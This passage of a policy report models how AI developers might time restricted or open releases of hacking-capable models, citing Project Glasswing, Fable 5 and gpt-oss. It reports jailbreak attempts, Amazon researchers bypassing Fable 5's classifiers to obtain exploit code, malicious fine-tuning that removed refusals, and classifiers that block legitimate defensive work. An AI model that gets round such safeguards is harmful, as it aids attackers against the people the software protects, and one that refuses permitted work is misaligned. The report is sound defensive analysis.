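A developer can also give defenders a model before releasing it publicly, which creates a defender-first window. Commey counts the window as successful if defenders have protections in place before the public release and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the model. It does not count as a success if defenders only receive the model, or use it to find flaws that nobody fixes.

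If the selected defenders deploy protection at a rate μ (mu) per year and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>)

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that one side or the other has finished by the time it closes. For Commey's illustrative values, μ = 2.5 and λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95, a three-month window gives

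2.5/3.45 × (1 − e<sup>−0.8625</sup>) ≈ 0.72 × 0.58 ≈ 42%

and a one-year window gives about 70%. The table compares these results with cases where defenders are slower or attackers faster.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Three-month window | One-year window | Window that never closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95) | 42% | 70% | 72% |
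| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 13 months (λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95) | 10% | 26% | 34% |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 3 months (λ<sub>S</sub> = 4) | 31% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ<sub>S</sub> = 4) | 8% | 11% | 11% |

In the bottom row, defenders would have only an 11% chance of benefiting in time even if the developer kept the model from the public for a year. Withholding it for longer would achieve almost nothing. Helping defenders deploy in five months would raise their chance to 38%, so money for writing and testing patches would do more good than further secrecy.

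The formula treats attackers as equally likely to find a substitute in the first week of the window and in any later week. That may suit theft, which could happen at any time, but it poorly describes waiting for an open model. Suppose an open model arrives exactly five and a half months later, the middle of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for hacking. With μ = 2.5 and a one-year window, defenders would succeed 68% of the time. The formula gives only 53% for the same average wait, because it includes some attackers who find a substitute very early.

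An open model would also reach both sides on the same day, whereas the two searches are independent in Commey's formulas. So if everyone were waiting for the next open release, restriction would give neither side earlier access. Attackers would get a lead only by obtaining a model another way, such as theft, or by using the open model sooner than defenders did.

### Four policies, each best in some cases

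Commey uses a fuller version of the model to compare four policies:

- controlled access, through the developer's own servers or another gate
- a defender-first window, followed by an open-weight release with safeguards
- immediate open weights with safeguards
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions

The comparison includes the harm from sophisticated and opportunistic attackers, the protection defenders provide, the benefits of wider access, and the lasting disadvantage of releasing a model that nobody can withdraw. It assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter many opportunists.

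With Commey's illustrative values, the best option is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, slightly ahead of immediately releasing open weights with safeguards. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because the calculation did not allow windows longer than two years.

Each policy is best for some combination of values. Controlled access is best when opportunistic misuse would be common and sophisticated attackers find substitutes slowly. As opportunistic misuse falls, the best choice shifts to a window and then to immediate release with safeguards. Minimal restrictions are best only when there is so little opportunistic misuse that safeguards mostly hinder legitimate users.

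Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and repeated this with narrower and wider ranges for each input. For the middle range, Commey reports that safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. But controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of combinations with the narrow ranges, and in 32.3% with the wide ones, almost as often as safeguarded open weights (33.4%).

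Each percentage is the share of a chosen set of possibilities that a policy covers, not the chance that the policy is right, and a different set would give different percentages. Someone could quote the 43.6% figure to defend open release, but a supporter of controlled access could widen the ranges until that policy did nearly as well.

Within the ranges tested, the case for controlled access depended more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly sophisticated attackers could get around the controls. Controlled access was the better option in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. It was better in 25.3% of the cases in which attackers were slowest to find substitutes relative to defenders, and 12.9% of those in which they were fastest. The assumed benefits of wider access also had a large effect. Most arguments about withholding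 models concentrate on the speed of substitution, and may therefore give too little weight to these other factors.

### A game between a developer, an attacker and a defender

Landolt and colleagues model the patching race described earlier as a game. The defender still has more steps to complete, and the attacker can still study the patch once it is released. Each round lasts a week, and both sides attempt one step per round. Each side's chance of success depends on the AI model it has. After the patch is released, users take about nine weeks to install it.

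The developer moves first. It can give a new model to both sides, keep it from both, or give it to the defender now and the attacker later. It knows that both sides will then play as well as they can, and it weighs the harm to the defender against the drawbacks of delaying the release.

When both sides received each new model, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's total losses changed little, falling by about 4%. Keeping the newest model from both sides also gives the defender no lead, because both then use the previous one.

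Giving a new model to the defender first creates a lead. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access window in the game was 24 rounds, or about 168 days, and it brought the attack frequency back down from 0.34 to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues see this as support for programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview.

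The window works because of the success probabilities. The table shows the average time each side would need to deal with a single flaw at those probabilities, assuming the attacker doesn't study the patch.

| Models in use | Attacker's time to a working exploit | Defender's time to a released patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
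| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

The defender usually releases a patch before the attacker has an exploit when both sides use GPT-4o, but the attacker usually finishes first when both use Mythos Preview. The window lets the defender finish first again, although many users will still be installing the patch when the exploit is ready.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the extra attacks to the defender's longer list of steps. But AI's uneven improvement across those steps may also have contributed. In their figures, the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rose from 4% to 26%, proportionally more than the chance of successfully testing a patch, which rose from 12% to 37%. If AI had improved more at testing than at writing exploits, the result might have been different.

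Landolt and colleagues had five copies of GPT-5.1 estimate these probabilities from benchmark results and the developers' own reports. Each copy had a different role, such as malware specialist or compliance officer. When the researchers varied the estimates to reflect the copies' disagreements, a defender-first window was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases for each new model. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the five copies may share the same mistakes.

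The length of the window is even less certain. It falls from 24 weeks to 12 if there is one flaw instead of two. It also depends on what the delay costs the developer, and Landolt and colleagues had no data on that. They tried a range of costs and reported the result for one where the best window was longer than zero but shorter than the game's maximum.

Most importantly, Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker finds no substitute during the window and keeps the previous model until the developer decides otherwise. Their game therefore shows the value of a lead while it lasts, but not whether a developer can keep it for that long. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 per year, there would be a 35% chance that a sophisticated attacker had a substitute within 168 days. If attackers needed three months on average to find one, the chance would be 84%. An open model that appeared four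 to seven months after the closed one could also arrive before the window closed.

### Where weaker constraints enter

Lack of scruples can raise λ<sub>S</sub> by giving attackers more ways to find a substitute. Commey adds up the rates of independent routes. Suppose attackers and defenders can both wait for an open model or build their own, at a combined rate of 0.70 a year. If buying stolen access adds 0.15 for attackers and stealing the weights adds 0.10, their rate becomes 0.95. This division among routes is invented, but the gap between the two sides is the same as in Commey's example. The illegal routes would cut attackers' average wait from about 17 months to 13.

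Money and skill can have the same effect as weak ethics. In the model, each side puts more effort into finding a substitute if it values the capability more or finds searching easier. A well-funded spy agency might therefore find one before a small hospital even if both used only legal routes, so a high λ<sub>S</sub> doesn't prove that weak ethics caused the head start.

Weaker constraints also matter after an attacker has the model. Commey considers the delay between the release of the weights and their effective use, which can differ between attackers and defenders. An attacker who skips testing, legal review and approval has a shorter delay. With Commey's illustrative values, immediate release with safeguards is better than the defender-first window only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers do. If attackers are usually quicker, that is a reason to give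 defenders a head start.

Attackers' lack of scruples is not by itself a reason to hold a model back or to release it to everyone at once. Withholding a model delays attackers less if they are willing to steal it or buy stolen access, which weakens the case for control. But attackers who skip checks can start using a new model before defenders do if everyone gets it at the same time, which strengthens the case for giving defenders access first.

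Defenders gain less from a window when their own checks slow deployment. If extra testing and approvals doubled their average deployment time from about five months to ten, the chance of success in a one-year window would fall from 70% to 51%, with λ<sub>S</sub> still at 0.95. Some of that testing is necessary, but approvals that only add waiting time lower the chance of success without any benefit.

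Testing also slows the defender in the game. With Mythos Preview, testing a patch takes the defender 2.7 weeks on average, and the defender is about three weeks slower than the attacker. If the attacker had to test exploits as carefully, the two would finish at nearly the same time. Landolt and colleagues also found that the speed of writing and testing patches affected the defender's losses more than any of the attacker's abilities did. Privacy law is not part of these results and would affect them only if it delayed a defender's access to the model or to the data needed to use it.

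### Attackers whom restriction does stop

Restriction works better against opportunists. Someone who would misuse a model they could download for free, but would not buy a stolen account or rent servers to run an alternative, has a λ close to zero. If the developer withholds the model, they may never get an adequate substitute. This protection has value even though an intelligence agency can get around the restriction.

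For an opportunist, even a freely available alternative may not be a substitute. Williams and colleagues describe three conditions for a developer to match a rival's weaker safeguards without adding to misuse: attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no extra ability from using both models. Williams and colleagues thought the third condition unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more harmful together. A criminal might, for example, use one model to write convincing messages and another to write code.

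The evidence from underground forums fits the first two conditions better for skilled people than for beginners. Some forum members switched to downloadable models, but many kept asking for free access to criminal chatbots. Some of these people had a capable alternative in principle, but they either didn't know how to use it or didn't think it was worth the trouble.

Safeguards can be useful even if a skilled user can remove them. In Commey's illustrative case, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. Those figures are assumptions, but the trade-off is real. A model that refuses to write an exploit may stop a casual attacker, but it may also stop a maintainer who needs the exploit to check a patch. A safeguard's value depends more on how many people of each kind it affects than on whether an expert can get around it.

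The line between sophisticated and opportunistic attackers can also move. Once Artex was free to download, an opportunist who had lacked a useful substitute could get one, even though the model itself was no better. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the framework moved less skilled people into the Goldilocks zone.

The release of GLM-5.3's weights offers a rough test of how much harm a widely available substitute adds. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalled writing some weeks earlier that an open-weight Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking, and more than a month later there was little public evidence of a great change. Lambert expected such a release to cause more incidents, but not a disaster.

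Then critical flaws in widely used software surged in October, and some people began calling it "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. Neither month is strong evidence on its own. A surge in disclosed flaws may mean defenders are finding and fixing more of them, and a quiet month after a release may only mean attackers are still learning to use the model.

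### Where the papers agree, and what nobody has measured

Both 2026 papers conclude that what matters is how quickly each side can act, not how powerful the model is. Giving defenders access first protects people only if the defenders finish something useful before attackers catch up. Neither paper gives much support to a rule based only on a model's capability. Two equally capable models could call for different policies if attackers had a substitute for only one of them.

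The papers also agree that a developer's own interests may lead it to the wrong policy. Landolt and colleagues expect a developer that loses money from delay to choose too short a window. Commey points out that a developer that sells access can profit from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer, and so may restrict a model too much. A developer may also restrict a model too little if an open release wins customers while misuse harms other people.

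A window is the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases in the game, but in 31.3% of cases in Commey's middle range. Much of this difference comes from what each paper includes. The game leaves out opportunists and substitutes, and it counts the benefits of wider public access only through a penalty for delay. Commey includes all three, but represents defenders' work with a single deployment rate instead of tracking each patch. We can't use either set of percentages to decide whether a window is best for a real model.

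Commey lists six things that someone would have to measure first:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into tested protection that is actually in place
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
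- how much extra protection comes from letting more defenders take part, and how easily each side turns the capability into attack or protection
- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems

The measured lag of open models answers only part of the first question, because it shows when an open model reached a certain score, not when a particular group stole a better model or learned to use the open one. Figures on patching cover only the last part of the third question, because they start when the patch comes out and leave out the time defenders spent finding the flaw and writing the fix.

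Developers could collect some of the missing evidence during their next restricted release. They know when each selected defender received the model, and they could ask when that defender found a flaw, released a patch and saw users install it. They could also record how often the model refused legitimate work. A three-month window would usually end too soon if defenders took an average of five months to get from access to deployed protection, but it might be long enough for most of them if the average were three weeks.

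The number of opportunists is harder to measure, because most of them appear only after a release. Researchers could compare misuse of similar models that developers released in different ways, or track criminals' prices, as Hughes and colleagues proposed. This is probably the most valuable gap to fill, because the amount of opportunistic misuse changed the case for controlled access more than the speed of substitution did in Commey's comparisons. There is also less evidence about opportunistic misuse than about how far open models trail.

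## What have restricted and open releases shown in practice?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could turn an opening sentence into several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only the smallest version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, about nine months after the announcement. Commey treats this staged release as the standard example of using time as a policy tool.

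The delay was shorter for anyone determined to get GPT-2. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have helped, but GPT-2's text often became incoherent, so spammers may have had little use for it. The episode showed that a developer can release a model in stages, but it gave little evidence about whether doing so prevents harm.

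### Who had Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic had stronger reasons for caution in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code that automated tests of the video program FFmpeg had run five million times.

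Anthropic expected other developers, some possibly less careful, to build similar models soon. It set up Project Glasswing to let selected defenders repair important software first. The table shows how access changed during the year and when two comparable open-weight models appeared.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations have Mythos Preview |
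| 2 June | About 150 more organisations join |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, which blocks hacking tasks, and Glasswing members get Mythos 5, which allows them |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off both new models after a US government order |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations have Mythos 5 back |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for everyone |
| Late August | Mythos 5 starts scanning business customers' code, and Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 is available |
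| 6 October | Security teams can apply for three levels of access |
| November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in model usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Most companies, hospitals and independent researchers got nothing directly, though they benefited when a partner fixed software they used.

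Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged in June that the first group had included few organisations from power, water, health care and communications. The new members came from more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also getting access. The expansion brought the total to roughly 200 organisations, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

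### What the first users repaired

Firefox is the clearest success. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the weaker Claude Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Mozilla controls the code and can update most users' browsers automatically, so the fixes could reach people months before a comparable open model existed. This was probably a successful defender-first window in Commey's sense, but nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws an attacker would have found or used.

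Repairs went much more slowly where outsiders found the flaws. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had these results for flaws rated high or critical:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers agreed they were real and this serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | about 530 |
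| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include 175 that Anthropic reported without checking, because some maintainers preferred to get reports directly. If the unchecked flaws were real and serious at the same rate as the checked ones, there were nearly 3,900 such flaws in total, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them.

Anthropic gave some good reasons for the low number. Many of the reports were recent, and its count may have missed patches that maintainers made without announcing them. But some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. That figure isn't limited to serious flaws, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a weaker model can achieve more if its user can change the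 code.

Anthropic says Glasswing gives the most important defenders an advantage over attackers. The results support this for an organisation like Mozilla. By May, however, the programme's work on open-source software had mostly produced a long list of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to an attacker who stole it.

Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, went further, telling Fortune (2026) that everything his company had seen showed defenders using AI far more effectively than attackers, and that Mythos helped to remove whole classes of weakness. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and a major investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the programme's success. It also has far more security engineers than most organisations, so his claim may be true of Amazon but not of a hospital.

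### What attackers had in the meantime

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. If Lambert was right that GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the first open model of this class arrived less than three months later. Based on AISI's tests, it arrived in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in those tests. Selected defenders therefore had roughly five to seven months before attackers could download a similar model.

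Closed competitors may have caught up sooner. In mid-July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that he thought OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps Moonshot's Kimi 3, had forced Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in its subscriptions. But he was discussing general-purpose products, which may differ more at hacking than at everyday work.

A headline on the technology site VKTR refers to a report that an unauthorised group accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous AI", apparently Mythos Preview, days after its launch. If the report is correct, keeping the model's weights on company servers did not stop the group from getting around the restriction. The headline gives no details of what the group did or how long its access lasted.

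Public accounts of attacks during these months do not show attackers working at the level of Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) describes an attacker who built an exploit for a critical flaw nine hours after its disclosure, then used it against government customers of the security firm Dream. Companies typically took 43 days to patch such flaws in 2025. But someone else had already found this flaw, whereas Mythos Preview's most unusual ability was finding unknown flaws.

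Most of the autumn attacks with Artex used cheap Chinese models and exploited familiar kinds of weakness. The AI agent that Google caught exploiting flaws without human input came to light in November, more than two months after GLM-5.3 became available.

This evidence fits equally well with Glasswing having kept a dangerous ability from most attackers for several months and with most attackers not having needed it, because old passwords and unpatched servers were enough. A spy agency that had a model like Mythos Preview would have tried to hide it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

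### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after Glasswing began. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in April the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model but differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for misuse. When Fable's classifiers detect a request related to hacking or to biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic lifts the hacking restrictions for Mythos users it has vetted.

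The classifiers also screen for attempts to copy the model through distillation. If they work, they may both stop individual attackers and delay the next open substitute.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tests when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful tasks, and did not find one, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. This is good evidence that a casual attacker would fail. It is weaker evidence about a well-funded group with months to spare, because 25 people can work 1,000 hours in a week. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

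The classifiers also interrupt legitimate work, because Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless. At launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, so it doesn't measure the effect on defenders. If security work made up 3% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of those sessions, the average could still be below 5%.

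Anthropic kept the same arrangement in November, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The safeguards seem to have little effect on other uses. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The price of Mythos 5.2 was also about two-thirds lower than that of Mythos Preview, down from $25 to $8 per million input tokens, which helps vetted defenders with small budgets.

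This arrangement requires a hosted model, because anyone with Fable's weights could run them without the classifiers and have something close to Mythos.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Three days after the June launch, a US government order barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

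The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were always grounds for recalling a model, leading developers would have to stop all new releases.

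Anthropic later tested other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a stake in this finding because it wanted to redeploy its product, and the government may have worried that one bypass would lead to more serious ones. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

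Fortune (2026) reported that the government first let Mythos 5 return to what it called "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the main concern is who uses a model, because the government could approve a list of organisations but not millions of strangers. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer than the approved American ones.

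The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access then returned (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). By then, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic's older models stayed available, so defenders did not lose all their AI tools. There is no public evidence that the suspension prevented an attack. It showed that a government can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, which is useful if the model proves dangerous but harms people who depend on it.

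The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Schemes for choosing defenders

Before Glasswing existed, *Asymmetry by Design* proposed ways to give defenders better access than attackers, an approach it calls differential access. It describes three levels. Under Promote Access, a developer offers a low-risk capability openly and encourages defenders to use it. Under Manage Access, the developer vets users and monitors what they do. Under Deny by Default, the developer gives the capability to only a few defenders. The choice depends on how dangerous the model is, how securely a defender can use it, and how much other people depend on that defender.

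The paper also sketches four schemes:

- An accelerator would give many start-ups and established suppliers early access, and perhaps money, to build security products for critical infrastructure.
- An authorisation scheme would let a large number of security researchers use abilities such as writing exploits, while the developer monitored them.
- A rapid response force would bring together a small group of trusted defenders to try out new abilities and repair widely used software.
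- A testing service would keep the strongest model with its owner, which would carry out simulated attacks for organisations that wanted to check their defences.

Glasswing most resembles the rapid response force. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is closer to the authorisation scheme. It began as a way for security professionals to avoid some safeguards on weaker models, and since October it has had three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access.

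OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Escape, a company that sells security testing, joined both programmes in the same month. It explains that ordinary safeguards are a problem for its work because asking a model to prove that a broken access check is exploitable amounts to describing an attack, even if the tester only wants to get the check repaired. Escape's acceptance shows that specialists outside the largest firms can get in, but not how many applicants either company turns away.

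The testing service may suit a small water company better than direct access to the model would, because the company would not need to secure the model or employ anyone who could operate it. It would still need someone to fix the flaws the testers found, and the results from open-source projects suggest that fixing flaws could take much longer than finding them.

### Does vetting favour large firms?

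Critics of restricted access worry that it helps companies that are already powerful. Several of Glasswing's launch partners sell security products, so early access could help them against smaller competitors as well as against attackers. Commey also warns that controlled access may exclude defenders who can't afford it or don't meet its eligibility rules.

The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* partly bear this out. Independent researchers and maintainers can apply only for the lowest tier. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access, which may count against honest defenders in some countries. Anthropic and the US government together review every new organisation for the highest tier. As of October, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications from companies that wanted to offer customers products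 built on the models, although it had announced in August that it was helping existing partners build such products.

Anthropic's main reply is that protecting large suppliers also protects their users. It estimated that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, a major attack on just one could affect more than 100 million people. If only 200 organisations can have a model, it makes sense to start with large suppliers. This argument is persuasive for flaws in browsers and operating systems. But protecting suppliers does much less for a small firm that has left an old server exposed to the internet, the same mistake that harmed many of the autumn's victims.

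A second reply is that small defenders can benefit without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a security product can run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a suggested patch or an alert. The customer cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's own scanning tool began working this way in August for customers on Enterprise plans, and the company set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

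Such products are probably the best way to reach organisations with no security staff, but they leave small defenders dependent on the large suppliers whose advantage the critics object to. The credits pay for using Claude, which can help with patching as well as scanning, but they don't pay for maintainers' time, which was in short supply in May. To answer the objection properly, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to publish how many small organisations applied, how many they accepted, and how long those waited. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days, which would be much faster than most companies approve a new tool.

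### An open model tested at its worst

In August 2025 OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after postponing the release that summer for more safety testing. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so besides testing the version they planned to publish, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

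OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. They then trained it on biological tasks with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking contests in which it could run code. These versions did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company judged below its high-risk threshold in both areas. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss slightly increased what people could do in biology but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI decided to publish the weights based on these results.

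This is better evidence than a test with the safeguards on, because it accounts for what an attacker can do after downloading the model. It also compares the model with existing substitutes. But the comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgement of o3, and the test could not include tools that did not exist yet, such as Artex.

Within weeks of the release, the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used the smaller gpt-oss model to write its attack scripts. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The episode showed that even a small open model could do some of this work, and that a laboratory demonstration can easily be mistaken for real misuse. Attackers who used Artex in 2026 mostly chose newer Chinese models, so withholding gpt-oss would probably have made little difference to them.

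### What open weights give small defenders

Defenders can use an open model without being vetted. A volunteer can use it to check a program on the day the model comes out, and a security firm can adapt it to an unusual kind of equipment. Defenders also don't have to explain to a company why they need an exploit. Open models can also be far cheaper to use, as AISI's test runs showed.

Open models have a practical privacy advantage for defenders who handle other people's records. Anthropic keeps all exchanges with its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default so that it can detect misuse, though it logs when its staff look at them and exempts some customers. A hospital using a hosted model to investigate a break-in might still have to send patients' details to an outside company, and its lawyers would have to approve that. If the hospital ran an open model on its own computers, the details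 would stay there, avoiding much of the delay that privacy law causes.

The June suspension shows the value of not depending on a single provider. A team that had built its work around Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday evening, while a team with a downloaded model could keep working. Few small organisations own the hardware to run the largest open models, but several companies can host the same model, so an organisation can switch to another host if one withdraws it.

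Many American companies have chosen Chinese open models for such reasons. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and says the models are popular because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. It calls their spread a security risk and warns that removing them later would take years. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

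The chairs are worried about dependence on Chinese suppliers, which is a separate concern from attackers misusing open weights. Running a model locally keeps data away from its developer, but the model could still have hidden weaknesses, which is a fair reason for caution at a power company. Criminals, however, would ignore a ban and keep using the same models. American defenders would then be under one more restriction that attackers ignore, at least until an American open model could replace the ones they had lost. By recommending American open models, the chairs accept much of the case for open weights.

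### Withholding discoveries

The most recent case concerns knowledge AI has already produced. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used their models to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments, messages and software updates. The companies told the US government about weaknesses they had found in systems now in use. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

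In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the findings. The statement is also too recent for anyone to know whether the restriction works.

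Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she says nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If researchers elsewhere can make the same discovery, a pause would mainly keep well-meaning cryptographers from preparing for it.

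Her argument depends on how soon others could repeat the work. Open models have trailed by months, but replacing a widely used cryptographic system takes years because the change has to reach bank cards, old equipment and stored documents as well as web browsers. A short period of secrecy could not cover the whole replacement, though it could give engineers time to start on the most exposed systems before attackers knew where to look.

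Anthropic had published other cryptographic results. On 30 November it released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. The papers included one new attack, and because it was public, a panel of outside cryptographers could examine it. They found that it did not break the US standards based on lattices. Only people whom the companies and the government choose to inform can check the unpublished weaknesses in this way.
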